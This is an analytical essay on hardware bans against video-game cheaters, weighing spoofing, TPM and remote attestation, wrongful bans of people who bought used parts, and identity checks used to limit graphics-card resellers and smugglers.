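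Other publishers are more open. In May 2026, NetEase announced that it had permanently banned 485 accounts but only three devices from its shooter Marvel Rivals, according to VGC's *Marvel Rivals executes ‘immediate, targeted purge’ after cheating spikes following weekend update* (2026).

### Cheap names

Ford and Strauss (2008) argued that people usually misbehave online because they can throw their identities away, rather than because they are anonymous. A player known only as "Dragon57" still has good reason to behave if losing that name would hurt.

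*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much everyone else loses when names are free. In each round of its model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each player either cooperates with the other or exploits them. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each. If only one cooperates, the exploiter gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If neither cooperates, both get nothing.

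If players can't change their names, they can cooperate with nearly everyone and punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. That punishment outweighs the extra point a player gains by exploiting someone. An exploiter who can freely take a new name avoids it by returning as what looks like an honest beginner.

The players can still protect themselves by making all newcomers "pay their dues", which means that established players exploit newcomers often enough that nobody wants to start again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, so that the average stay is ten rounds, they have to do this about 58% of the time. The average player then ends up with about 9.5 points instead of 10, and honest beginners bear much of this small loss. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do substantially better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. The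 50 wins that Overwatch 2 requires are a mild version of these dues.

An entry fee is the obvious alternative, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out altogether. A compromise fee can fail to deter some rich players and still exclude some poor ones. Blizzard's original phone rule had this problem, since it shut out honest players with prepaid phones while a determined cheater could pay for another contract.

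They preferred to give each person one identifier that could never be replaced. A trusted intermediary would check the person's identity and then certify a pseudonym without seeing it, so that neither the game nor the intermediary could connect the pseudonym to a real name. The Korean account rule had a similar aim, but it relied on a government number and offered much less privacy.

A hardware ban avoids part of the trouble with entry fees. Honest players have already bought a PC, usually for other reasons as well, so the publisher needn't charge them anything extra. Only banned players have to replace or disguise their PCs. The PC works like a deposit that a player loses for cheating. Friedman and Resnick briefly mention deposits and note that they require a central authority to judge who has misbehaved. A game publisher has that authority, which many internet communities of the 1990s lacked.

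A year later, Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority to vouch that two identities belong to different people or machines, one party can nearly always pass itself off as many. A system could ask every participant to solve a hard computing puzzle, but a participant with ten times the computing power of the weakest could hold ten identities. If the system tests identities at different times, the number is unlimited, because the same computer can solve one puzzle after another. A cheater in a game needs only one identity at a time, so the same PC could pass the test again after every ban.

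Each of Blizzard's measures relied on an outside authority, the Korean state for social security numbers and phone companies for phone numbers. A hardware ban relies on the manufacturer that gave the component its number. Douceur warned that a system relying on an outside authority can fail when something apparently unrelated changes. A hardware ban fails if the PC can report a number that the manufacturer never assigned to the component.

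### What is an identity worth?

A simple model can show how much a ban needs to cost. Let v be the value of a day's cheating to the cheater, meaning the most they would pay for it, and let p be the chance that the publisher bans them on any given day. If p stays constant, an identity lasts 1/p days on average, so a 5% daily chance gives 20 days. The identity therefore yields about v/p before the cheater loses it. If a new identity costs C, cheating pays when

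v/p > C

or, equivalently, when v > pC. The second version compares the value of one day's cheating with the average daily cost of replacing banned identities.

When the publisher bans only accounts, C is the price of an account, A. With a hardware ban, the cheater also has to get past the check on the machine and will choose the cheapest way of doing it:

C = A + min(H, S, B)

Here H is the cost of new hardware, S the cost of spoofing, and B the cost of borrowing a machine.

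The table uses invented numbers for two cheaters. A casual cheater values cheating at $1 a day and a keen one at $8. With a 5% daily chance of a ban, an identity is worth $20 to the casual cheater and $160 to the keen one.

| Illustrative case | Cost of a new identity | Casual cheater ($20) | Keen cheater ($160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free account, account ban | $0 | Continues | Continues |
| $40 game, account ban | $40 | Stops | Continues |
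| Free account, hardware ban, $200 part | $200 | Stops | Stops |
| $40 game, hardware ban, $200 part | $240 | Stops | Stops |
| Free account, hardware ban, $15 spoofing | $15 | Continues | Continues |
| $40 game, hardware ban, $15 spoofing | $55 | Stops | Continues |

A hardware ban makes the most difference in a free game, where it raises the cost of returning from nothing to the $200 price of a replacement part. But if spoofing works and costs $15, the ban adds only $15, even if the banned part is a $2,000 graphics card. Borrowing a machine also limits the added cost, which in a Korean café would have been an hourly fee.

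Even without spoofing, a hardware ban may cost the cheater less than the $200 price of a new part. If the cheater can sell the banned part for $150, replacing it costs only $50, and the keen cheater keeps cheating. But a ban that covers several components could cost much more than $200, because the cheater would have to replace them all.

A publisher that can't stop cheap spoofing can still try to catch cheaters faster. If a new identity costs $15, the casual cheater gives up once the daily chance of a ban passes about 7%. The keen cheater gives up only above 53%, which means he would be losing an identity roughly every two days. If the 2016 story is true, the player in it was losing copies at about that rate.

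A cheater could realistically spend $8 a day. Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*, found cheats on sale for $10 to $240 a month, and $240 a month is $8 a day. In 2026, Riot blocked cheating equipment for its shooter Valorant that cost about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Valorant anti-cheat update soft-bricks $6,000 cheating hardware*. Spread over two years of daily use, that is also about $8 a day, not counting the cost of any bans. These buyers would hardly notice an extra $15, and some might put up with $200.

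The model leaves out what a player loses in the first ban. Someone who has played honestly for years may have a rank, paid items and friends on the account, so their first ban could hurt far more than C. A cheater on a throwaway account has none of these to lose. Account bans may therefore deter ordinary players from trying a cheat once quite well, while hardware bans matter more for people Blizzard has already banned.

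It also treats p as constant, although Blizzard bans many cheaters in waves. Someone who starts just after a wave may use an account for weeks, which makes each identity more valuable. Blizzard accepts the delay partly because sophisticated cheats take time to analyse and partly because it wants to catch users off guard.

### A million banned accounts

The number of accounts Blizzard has penalized for cheating in Overwatch 2 has grown quickly since the game's launch. esports.gg's *Overwatch 2 penalizes over 100000 accounts for cheating* reported an early count of more than 100,000, mostly permanent bans. TechRadar's *Blizzard has banned 250,000 Overwatch 2 cheaters since launch* put the total at 250,000 in 2023. Dot Esports reported more than half a million by August 2024, and Blizzard reported 800,000 in January 2025. By December 2025, the total was over one million, according to Blizzard's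 article *Protecting Play* (Leah, 2025).

These are counts of banned accounts, though headlines often call them cheaters. One person with ten banned accounts adds ten to the total. The definition may also have changed. In August 2024, Blizzard reported 40,000 penalties for deliberately grouping with cheaters on top of its half million, but Leah includes such players in the million.

The published totals can't show whether bans deter anyone. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 people are cheating, Blizzard bans 5% of them each day, and they all come straight back. Blizzard then bans 500 accounts a day. If a higher cost of returning drives away half the cheaters, while better detection doubles the daily chance of a ban to 10%, Blizzard still bans 500 accounts a day, so the total grows as fast as before even though cheating has fallen by half.

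Blizzard's real figures are just as hard to interpret. The total rose by roughly 60,000 a month between August 2024 and January 2025. Over the next 11 months, it may have risen by as little as 18,000 a month, though the company publishes only round numbers. Fewer people may have been cheating, or Blizzard may have been missing more of them. Finding out would require an estimate of how many matches contained a cheater, which the totals don't provide.

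### The price of a cheat

What people pay for cheats is better evidence. Collins and colleagues, mostly at the University of Birmingham, studied 80 websites that sold cheats in Europe and North America. They estimated that the sites had between 30,000 and 174,000 customers a month and took in $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

The range is wide because the researchers had no sales records for most sites. They multiplied each site's traffic by its average price and by the share of visitors who might buy, which they assumed was 0.7% to 4%, based on ordinary online shopping. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from that share. They could partially check their method against payment records from a court case, which showed that one seller had sold 5,848 cheats for the game Destiny 2 in 19 months. Their method gave at most 3,699, so the estimates may well be too low, at least for some sellers.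 Both ends of the range imply that a typical customer spends about $35 a month.

The researchers compared defences by running 14 experiments on 11 popular shooters. They tried harmless versions of common cheating techniques and recorded whether the game blocked them, crashed or banned the test account. They then ranked the games, partly by how severe their responses were, and compared the ranking with average cheat prices on 21 sites.

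Cheat prices correlated strongly with the strength of a game's defences (0.948) and hardly at all with its number of players (-0.101). Cheats for well-defended games were also unavailable more often. Over 37 days, cheats for Valorant, which had the strongest defences, were available 50% of the time on average, compared with 98% for Battlefield 1, which had the weakest.

This fits the idea that cheaters respond to costs, but the price of a cheat is a running cost, separate from the model's C, because the cheater pays it whether or not a ban comes. If the subscription costs s a day, cheating is worthwhile when (v − s)/p > C. A $60 monthly subscription costs $2 per usable day if the cheat always works, and $4 if it works half the time. By raising this cost, strong defences can drive out casual cheaters before anyone gets banned.

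Hardware bans may raise the subscription price too. Collins and colleagues argue that these bans make it riskier to test an attack and harder to develop a cheat. A developer who triggers 50 bans while testing has to pay for 50 new identities, and would probably pass some of that cost on to customers.

The study can't show how large this effect is. Checking for hardware identifiers was only one of the 14 experiments, and the games that did well usually had several other strong defences. Collins and colleagues found that Call of Duty: Warzone didn't use hardware bans. Cheat forums suggested that it used hardware identifiers to match suspected cheaters with each other. Warzone ranked eighth of the 11 games, yet its cheats were available 72% of the time, compared with 88% for Battlefield 2042, which ranked third.

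Overwatch 2 came sixth, ahead of Warzone and Apex Legends, although both run anti-cheat software with deeper access to the PC. The researchers noted that Overwatch 2 banned accounts for lighter offences than other games did and required a new phone number for each account. Its cheats were also expensive. The phone rule may have raised their price, but so may the stricter bans, and a correlation across 11 games can't separate the two or rule out other causes, such as players of some games being willing to pay more. Comparing one game's cheat prices before and after it introduced hardware bans would be more convincing, especially if the publisher changed nothing else at the same time.

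## How well do hardware bans hold, and whom do they hit by mistake?

People upgrade PCs one part at a time, so a publisher that bans a machine has to decide how much of it must change before it counts as a different one. Requiring few changes lets cheaters return at little expense, but requiring many also bans strangers who bought the cheaters' old parts.

Anti-cheat software reads several identifiers so that a ban can still apply after a player upgrades a part. *Playing Dirty Without Cheating*, a talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia at the DEF CON 33 security conference in 2025, listed identifiers that hardware bans take from the memory modules, motherboard, network adapter, graphics card and drives, along with some details of the Windows installation. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) describes an evaluation of four anti-cheat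 systems, two of which logged hardware identifiers continuously. One of those was Vanguard, Riot's anti-cheat software for Valorant.

### A PC with one new part

Suppose a publisher bans a cheater's PC by denylisting five identifiers, one each for the motherboard, memory, network adapter, graphics card and drive. The cheater then sells the graphics card and buys another. The cheater's PC now matches four of the five entries, and the buyer's PC matches one.

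If the publisher requires only one match for a ban, it blocks both the cheater and the stranger. If it requires two to four, it blocks only the cheater. If it requires all five, it blocks neither, because the cheater's new graphics card doesn't match.

A middle setting looks ideal here only because a single part changed owners. The table shows what happens when people replace more parts or buy more of them.

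| Matches needed for a block | Parts the cheater must change | Buyer of one part | Buyer of three parts | Buyer of the whole PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | 4 | Plays | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | 3 | Plays | Blocked | Blocked |
| 4 | 2 | Plays | Plays | Blocked |
| 5 | 1 | Plays | Plays | Blocked |

If a ban applies when at least k of a computer's n identifiers match a banned machine, a cheater has to change n − k + 1 parts to avoid it, and an innocent person can safely buy up to k − 1 parts from that machine. These two numbers add up to n, so raising k by one lets an innocent buyer safely own one more part but also means a cheater has to change one fewer.

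No threshold for the number of matching parts can separate a cheater who keeps three parts and replaces two from a stranger who puts three of the cheater's old parts in a PC with two of their own, because both match on three parts. To tell them apart, the publisher needs other information, such as the account's age or which parts it has recorded together before.

The publisher can make matching a little more reliable by giving some parts more weight. Replacing a motherboard is expensive and tedious, while reformatting a drive can change its volume serial number in minutes, so a matching motherboard is better evidence than a matching volume serial number. But if a manufacturer gave thousands of boards the same placeholder number, a publisher that relied on that number to ban one owner would block the others too.

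The publisher must also decide whether to add a banned PC's new parts to the denylist each time it recognises the PC. Suppose a ban requires three matching parts, and the cheater replaces one part a week but keeps trying to log in. If the publisher adds each new part, the cheater always has at least four listed parts and never gets back in. If it doesn't, the cheater returns in the third week. Adding parts makes the ban much harder to escape, but if one match were enough, it would also spread the ban to every part in an innocent buyer's PC, and then to whoever bought those parts next.

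### Numbers from a machine the cheater controls

Cheaters can often change an identifier, such as a graphics card's UUID, without replacing the part, because they control the PC that reports it. The discussion above assumes that they have to replace the part.

The weak point of a hardware ban is usually the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which has full access to the hardware and memory. A program running there can change the information other programs receive about the machine. Many anti-cheat programs therefore run in the kernel too. The order in which programs start then matters because, according to Mohamed of Riot's anti-cheat team, whatever loads early when a PC starts usually has more privileges and can manipulate what loads later.

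Collins and colleagues report that cheat websites sell spoofing software, but that most of it changes only what the PC reports, which anti-cheat software can detect. Changing the number stored in the part itself is more reliable. The Birmingham team did this with a motherboard and memory modules, but it took several failed attempts and some delicate physical work, so few players would try it themselves.

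Working spoofing software can change five hardware identifiers about as easily as one, so the number that must match to trigger a ban makes little difference to a cheater. It matters a great deal to someone who has bought a used part. Where spoofing is easy, a strict matching rule may therefore mostly catch people who aren't trying to evade anything.

### Security chips and start-up checks

Game publishers have responded by requiring security features that give them evidence from outside Windows. The most important is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that holds cryptographic keys. On modern PCs it is usually part of the main processor. A TPM's private key can sign a message without leaving the chip, like the key in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

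In */dev*, a 2024 post about bringing Vanguard to League of Legends, the Riot developer mirageofpenguins gave two reasons for requiring a TPM. It helps Vanguard check whether other software is trustworthy, and, more importantly, it is a hardware identifier that is very hard to swap. Riot can ban the chip itself, so a player who turns it on has something to lose.

When Secure Boot is on, the PC's firmware starts only software signed with a trusted key, which makes it harder for a cheat to load before Windows. The TPM can keep a record of what started.

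Some cheats avoid Windows by using an add-in card that reads the game's memory directly. A feature called the IOMMU can stop such a card because it controls which devices can access which parts of memory, but it has to be working from the moment the PC starts. Riot's team found that the firmware on some motherboards reported this protection as active when it had failed to start properly, which left a brief gap for a cheat to enter. Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock published security advisories about the flaw, and Mohamed said manufacturers had produced firmware updates to fix it.

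Riot then began stopping certain players from launching Valorant until they updated. Mohamed wrote that a restriction means the PC's configuration is too similar to those of cheaters who hide from Vanguard, and that Riot doesn't necessarily suspect the player of cheating.

If the game checks these settings on the player's own PC, a cheat can falsify the result. Remote attestation moves the check to a server. It works much like GPU attestation, except that the TPM signs the report, which covers how the PC started.

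A pass shows only that a PC started with certain protections on. The player can still cheat by plugging in a controller that steadies their aim, which is why EA, the publisher of Battlefield, keeps a list of prohibited devices.

### Black Ops 7 and Fortnite

Activision has required a TPM and Secure Boot for the PC version of Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 since the beta in October 2025. It added remote attestation at launch on 14 November, using Microsoft's Azure servers. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) said that remote attestation would prevent cheaters from bypassing or spoofing the protections, which a check on the player's PC could not do.

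Call of Duty's *Ready for Launch* (2025) reported that nearly 99% of matches in the beta had no cheaters. This can't be evidence for remote attestation, which hadn't started yet. Activision was also testing new machine-learning detection at the time, so it is unclear how much the TPM and Secure Boot contributed to the result.

People also dispute whether remote attestation can be bypassed. Techopedia mentions online claims that cheaters could get around the new protections, and Activision replied that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. If the flaw was real, the claim that the protections "cannot be bypassed" was too strong. Remote attestation is still better than trusting each player's PC, because Microsoft can fix a flaw for everyone.

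The requirements exclude some people who have never cheated. Sims, in *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud*, lists Call of Duty among the games that don't run on the Steam Deck, a handheld Linux PC. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 requires Secure Boot to run* notes that older PCs may lack Secure Boot or a TPM. Some owners of suitable PCs also had to wait, because a few motherboard manufacturers were still finishing updates for remote attestation shortly before the beta.

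Epic Games limited its requirements to tournament players, who have more at stake. Since 19 February 2026, it has required Secure Boot, a TPM and the IOMMU for every Fortnite tournament on PC. Epic Games' *New Fortnite Anti-Cheat PC Requirements and Latest Legal Action* says about 95% of Fortnite's PC players have machines compatible with Windows 11, which probably meet the requirements already or can without new hardware. The other 5% can't enter tournaments on their current PCs, but the announcement doesn't stop them from playing ordinary matches.

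This seems a sensible compromise. Tournament players have the strongest reason to cheat, and being shut out of a tournament harms a player less than being shut out of the whole game.

All these systems disadvantage Linux players. Linux lets users change the kernel, and mirageofpenguins argued that this makes it too hard for Vanguard to confirm that the kernel hasn't been tampered with. Riot counted just over 800 people playing League of Legends on Linux on the day before the 2024 post and decided that supporting them wasn't worth the risk. Blocking Linux from the biggest games presumably discourages people from playing on it, which tends to keep such counts low.

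### Battlefield 6

EA's Battlefield 6 is the best-documented public case of a publisher making an exception for innocent players. EA required a TPM from the start but was lenient with PCs that didn't fully comply, because some motherboard manufacturers had implemented the feature badly. Cheat developers eventually exploited this leniency.

EA tracks cheating with a "match infection rate", the share of matches spoiled by at least one proven or suspected cheater. EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) update for May reported a peak of 5.61% on 11 May. The next day, EA launched ranked matches and turned on several new defences, and by 19 May the rate had dropped to 3.14%. Most cheat developers then began faking TPM compliance, which got them past some of the new defences. By the end of the month, the rate had risen to 5.09%, reversing almost four-fifths of the improvement in 12 days.

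EA decided to end the leniency but first gave players a warning period to update their firmware. In its June figures, EA acknowledged that this delay would let cheating rise slightly. Strict enforcement began on 28 August.

EA reported in its *Battlefield 6* (2026) update for the fourth season that 98.76% of current players complied. Most of the other 1.24% were faking compliance or had some link to cheating or bots. EA didn't give the exact share, but in a game with a million players, 1.24% is 12,400 people, so fewer than 6,200 would be innocent. Many of them could probably comply by updating their firmware.

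The true number of people shut out is higher, because EA counted only current players. The 1.24% excludes Linux users, as well as people who already couldn't play because their PCs couldn't run Secure Boot.

It is hard to tell how much the stricter rule achieved. *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the match infection rate fell from 4.64% at the start of August to 2.89% on the 25th, three days before enforcement, so enforcement can't have caused the fall. The rate then rose to 3.24% by the 31st. EA also changed how it calculates the rate that month, after finding that other players' reports against highly skilled players had inflated it.

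*Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that EA blocked 439,945 attempts to cheat or tamper with the game that month. This was almost twice June's total of 226,592. The increase might mean that the rule was working, but it could also mean that more people were trying, or that the same people were trying repeatedly with PCs that no longer passed.

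### One test for every Windows program

Microsoft is making these checks a standard part of Windows. It announced Windows baseline protection in November 2026, with early access for testers and a wider release due in 2027. The feature combines eight existing protections, including the TPM, Secure Boot and rules that block unsigned or vulnerable drivers. According to Clubic's *Vos applications Windows 11 pourront bientôt refuser de démarrer*, a PC has to pass all eight, based on measurements that the TPM supplies at start-up.

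A program can ask Windows for a yes or no, or for a list of what is missing. For more important decisions, Windows can provide a signed token that the developer checks on its own servers. The developer decides what to do about a failure. Blizzard's Battle.net launcher is among the programs testing the feature, but TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* notes that none of the companies has announced plans to lock anyone out.

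Many honest players would fail today. Some turned off Secure Boot to install Linux alongside Windows. Others turned off memory integrity, one of the eight protections, to make their games run faster, as Microsoft suggested in 2022. Most of them can turn the settings back on. But Microsoft plans to raise the standard with each new version, so a PC that passes in 2027 could fail later without any change to it.

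Blizzard could use Microsoft's test instead of building its own, which would make spoofing harder in games whose anti-cheat software has less access to the PC. But the test only returns a yes or no, so Blizzard would still need a separate identifier to recognise a banned PC.

### Banned without cheating

At DEF CON 33, Collins and colleagues also showed that spoofing can harm someone who has never cheated. A cheater who can spoof identifiers to evade a ban can also use another person's identifiers and get them added to the denylist.

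The victim in the demonstration was Tom Chothia, one of the three researchers. When he logged in to Valorant on his own PC, Vanguard found its identifiers on the denylist and banned his account. The team warned that malware could get strangers banned in the same way, and that weaker anti-cheat systems don't have this problem because they don't ban hardware.

One successful prank doesn't show how often this happens, and a criminal would gain little from getting someone banned from a video game. It might be worth more against a professional player before a tournament, or a streamer who earns a living from one game. The denylist entry would look the same as a deserved one.

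The researchers concluded that any fix would make hardware bans much weaker. This is probably true of bans that rely on serial numbers, since Riot would have to stop treating a match as proof. A TPM might avoid this tradeoff if the publisher banned only chips that had signed a fresh message. But Riot already used TPMs in 2025 and Chothia still lost his account, so a match on the other identifiers was presumably enough for a ban. A TPM also wouldn't help if malware ran a cheat on the victim's own PC.

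### The used processor

In autumn 2026, a Valorant player in Germany reported being banned because of a used AMD processor he had bought through a classified advertisement. The processor worked perfectly until he started the game, which immediately kicked him out. According to his account in Cybernews' *Second-hand CPU leaves buyer with hardware ban, unable to access online games*, Riot's support staff told him that the processor was on Vanguard's list because its previous owner had cheated, and that he could do nothing about it. He added that the rest of his PC, including the motherboard and hard drive, was now on the list too.

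Phillip Koskinas, who runs anti-cheat at Riot, replied that he couldn't find the support ticket and thought the story unlikely. *Riot Says VALORANT Hardware Bans Don't Spread From One PC Part* (Kicevski, 2026) quotes his summary of the rules. Hardware bans last four months at most and apply only to the game in which Riot detected the cheating. When one component matches the denylist, Riot doesn't add the computer's other components to it. Koskinas did not say whether this processor was on the denylist.

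The dates at least fit the buyer's account. He said that Riot had logged the ban on 12 August and that he got the processor on 21 September. A four-month ban would have run until 12 December and kept him out for nearly 12 weeks.

Both statements about the other parts could also be honest. Riot Games' *Understanding Hardware ID (HWID) Bans* says that if someone logs in on a banned computer with a different account, Riot also bans that account for a set period, because its system treats the login as an attempt to evade the original ban. If this happened to the buyer, putting his old processor back would not have helped, and he could easily have concluded that Riot had banned his whole PC when it had actually banned his account.

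Riot's published rules are confusing in other ways. The support page describes hardware bans for threats and extreme behaviour. These bans cover all of Riot's games, and Riot won't reconsider them for at least a year. The page says only a handful of players have ever received one. Koskinas was talking about bans for cheating, which are shorter and cover one game. A buyer who looked up "hardware ban" on the support page would find the one-year minimum but not the four months for cheating.

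Koskinas said Riot had encountered fewer than a dozen cases of players inheriting a ban, according to TechSpot's *A Riot ban followed a used Ryzen CPU to its new owner*. He also said Riot can recognise internet cafés and bans hardware there only when several users repeatedly cheat. The small number is plausible, since a buyer has to get a part from a banned PC within four months and then play the same game. But it includes only people whose cases reached Riot and whom Riot believed. Others may have returned the part or stopped playing.

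The risk is probably greater with other anti-cheat systems. Tom's Hardware's *Buying used CPUs can expose users to existing bans from anti-cheat engines* reports that Easy Anti-Cheat applies its bans across all the games that use it, and that BattlEye's are permanent and global. It also notes that buyers can't check a part beforehand. Phone dealers, by contrast, can look up an IMEI on a block list. A similar public lookup for processors would help buyers, but cheaters could also use it to find out exactly which parts to replace, which is perhaps why publishers haven't built one.

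### When the whole console is banned

Game consoles avoid the matching problem because the manufacturer treats the whole machine as one device. Soon after the Switch 2 went on sale in June 2025, Nintendo began blocking consoles from its online services if their owners had used flash cartridges, which can hold copied games. The consoles could still play games offline. The block stayed with the console when somebody sold it or signed in with another account, so some second-hand buyers discovered it only when they tried to go online.

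Nintendo designs the hardware, writes the firmware and runs the online service, which makes spoofing much harder than on a PC. This makes the ban stronger, but it also hurts an innocent buyer more. The German player could in principle have bought another processor, but someone with a banned Switch 2 has to replace the entire console.

A used console is easier to test than a used processor. The buyer can ask the seller to connect the console to the internet before paying. To test a processor, the buyer would need to put it in a working PC and start every game they might want to play, and under Riot's rules they could lose their account by running the test.

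### Four months or forever

Riot's four-month limit protects buyers by keeping the denylist short. If a publisher bans the same number of parts every month, a denylist with a four-month limit never holds more than four months' worth. With permanent bans, it would hold 60 months' worth after five years, or 15 times as many, and most of those parts could still be in use or for sale.

A permanent ban also gives the cheater a reason to sell the processor. Someone with a four-month ban may keep a good processor and wait, but a permanently banned one is useful to them only for other games or for selling to a buyer who can't check whether it is banned.

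Because the bans expire, cheaters can return. A cheater who lasts 20 days before each ban, as in the earlier cost model, and then waits out 120 days can cheat about one day in seven. A permanent ban would prevent that cheating too, but it would matter less with faster detection. If the publisher catches him in three days, he can cheat only about 2% of the time.

Many banned players would cheat again. Riot once let banned League of Legends players write apologies to get their accounts back, and it banned 91% of those accounts again within six months. So four months without Valorant probably won't reform many people. But the four-month limit matters only for cheaters who are willing to wait, because those who buy a new part or spoof the old one are back within days.

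Letting a hardware ban expire therefore weakens it only slightly, provided that the publisher catches returning cheaters quickly. The developers of the shooter Arc Raiders may choose permanent hardware bans instead. They have made permanent bans the standard penalty for cheating and hope to add hardware bans by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arc Raiders publisher developing AI anti-cheat stack in escalating war with cheaters*. Permanent hardware bans would block more people who unknowingly buy a banned cheater's used parts.

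Appeals are a weaker safeguard, because a dishonest player can tell the same story as an honest one. A receipt for a used processor proves little, since two friends can easily write one. Riot's 2024 post listed seven explanations for claims of a false ban, the first being that the player had made it up. The list included neither second-hand parts nor copied identifiers, so a support agent who relied on it would have turned away both the German buyer and Chothia.

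Publishers also keep their evidence secret, which makes it hard for a player to contest a ban. A Brazilian player whom EA had banned from Battlefield 6 lost his appeal to the company and went to court. Gerke, in *Battlefield 6*, reports that the court ordered EA to restore his account. The player says this was because EA hadn't produced enough evidence. EA had banned his account, not his hardware, but secret evidence would cause the same problem with a hardware ban. He was a lawyer and could represent himself, which most people with a banned $200 processor can't do.

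The publisher's own records would be better evidence than a receipt. If Vanguard logs identifiers continuously, Riot could see that an account had played on the same PC for two years, and that the listed processor was a recent addition to four parts already on record. A returning cheater, by contrast, usually has a new account on a PC full of listed parts. Buying an old account wouldn't help the cheater much, because its history would be on someone else's PC.

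Such a rule would protect most buyers of single parts, but it wouldn't have protected Chothia. All of his PC's identifiers were on the denylist, and another account with the same identifiers had apparently cheated. A player who kept a clean main account and tried a cheat on a spare one would leave exactly the same records. mirageofpenguins says this is the second most common story behind claims of a false ban, so forgiving everyone who fits the pattern would let many real cheaters off.

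## Can sellers use device records to control who buys graphics cards?

A hardware ban takes effect after the sale, when the card may already have a new owner. A seller could act earlier by refusing to supply resellers or smugglers, but it may know almost nothing about the person buying the card. The seller does know the card's serial number, but this doesn't help because a new card has no history.

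A purchase limit is therefore only as strong as the seller's check on the buyer's identity. In practice, a shop that allows one card per customer is allowing one per account, payment card or delivery address. If a reseller can make $500 on each card, the limit stops him only when another identity costs more than that. A new email address is free, and a cousin might lend a name and address for $50.

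### Queues and lotteries

During the card shortage, resellers used bots, programs that can buy a card faster than a person can. Some sellers responded by making speed matter less. The FPS Review mentions a queue at the card maker EVGA, the Newegg Shuffle at the retailer Newegg, and a lottery that the card maker Zotac ran through the chat service Discord. Newegg brought its Shuffle back in 2025, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Priority Access May Be Your Best Shot*.

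A lottery removes the advantage of being fast, but people with many accounts still have better odds. Suppose 10,000 people each enter once for 1,000 cards, each with a 10% chance of winning. If a reseller adds 1,000 accounts, there are 11,000 entries, and the reseller can expect to win about 91 cards. Everyone else's chance falls to 9.1%, which they would hardly notice. At $500 a card, the reseller makes about $45,000.

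### Verified Priority Access

In 2022, Nvidia tested a programme called Verified Priority Access, which used records it already had to choose who got priority access to the RTX 4090, then its best gaming card. Selected people received an invitation inside GeForce Experience, Nvidia's companion app for its gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Testing Priority Access Program For RTX 4090 Founders Edition Buyers*.

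Nvidia's *Continuing The Verified Priority Access Trial Program* (2022) extended the trial to the RTX 4080 and let people sign up for an invitation. They had to sign up with the Nvidia account they used for GeForce Experience, and they had to have created it by 15 November 2022. Each invitation included a unique link for buying one card while supplies lasted.

Nvidia's Verified Priority Access programme returned in 2025 for the RTX 5090 and 5080. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia brings back scalper-beating Verified Priority Access program for RTX 50* reported that it was at first open only to people in the United States, at list prices of $1,999 and $999. Overclock3D's *Nvidia Priority Access comes to the UK and Europe* (2025) describes its later expansion to Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Italy.

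Nvidia has disclosed only part of how it chose buyers. Its 2022 page gives the account cut-off but doesn't explain how it picked among those who qualified. It was more specific in 2025, when a forum post quoted in Dataconomy's *Want an RTX 5090* (2025) said Nvidia would check "region, configuration, games, and app usage". So what was in somebody's PC and how they used it could affect whether they got a card. Nvidia didn't say how much playing was enough, and HotHardware called the full criteria a mystery. Secrecy makes it harder for resellers to do just enough to qualify, but it also means rejected applicants can't tell whether they failed a test or had bad luck.

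### Play history as evidence

A reseller can create a thousand accounts fairly quickly but can't easily give them two years of play. If Nvidia stores usage records with their arrival dates, nobody can add the missing years afterward. The cut-off date for creating an account works similarly. In 2025 it was 30 January, the day the new cards launched. Dataconomy reported the programme three weeks later, so anyone who created an account after reading the news was too late to qualify.

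A reseller could still have prepared, because the 2022 trial showed more than two years before the next launch that old accounts might be valuable. The records also come from software on the customer's own PC, so they can be spoofed, like the identifiers used in a hardware ban. Nvidia could treat 200 accounts that all report the same graphics card as one buyer, but it hasn't said whether it does, and spoofing would make the accounts look separate.

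Resellers may find it simpler to pay real gamers for their invitations. With a $500 markup, a reseller could offer a gamer $200 and keep $300. But he would have to find a different gamer for every card, which is slower than running a bot. Verified Priority Access could probably only slow resellers down. Nvidia's 2022 update mentions delighted buyers but gives no figure for how many resold their cards.

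The method also favours existing Nvidia customers. People building their first PC or switching from a console have no play history, and AMD card owners have little reason to run Nvidia's app. A long-standing Nvidia customer who avoids the app for privacy reasons may look just like a reseller with an empty account. Somebody with last year's best card and thousands of hours of play looks very genuine, although they need a new card less than most buyers do.

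These mistakes do less harm than a wrongful hardware ban, which stops someone from using a processor they have paid for. The programme covered a limited number of cards, and people without an invitation lost a chance to buy one at list price but could still try ordinary shops.

### Checking a company

Sellers of data-centre chips can find out much more about their customers, who are companies with owners, premises and contracts. Before a sale, the seller can check who owns the company and ask what it wants the chips for. Gigabyte, which builds Nvidia's chips into servers, requires customers to promise in writing not to divert them. It also tells customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed entities, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

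When the servers ship, the seller records their serial numbers against the buyer's name. An inspector can later visit the data centre and compare the machines there with the list. Nvidia calls its own visits "post-shipment verifications". The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carries out similar visits, called end-use checks.

The inspector has to account for the machines that aren't running as well as those that are, but may not need to open every box. If a tenth of the boxes are empty, opening 20 at random will reveal at least one empty box about 88% of the time. If the customer chooses which boxes to open, the inspector learns almost nothing about the others. The inspector also has to write down serial numbers, or the customer could move the same servers to the next site and show them again.

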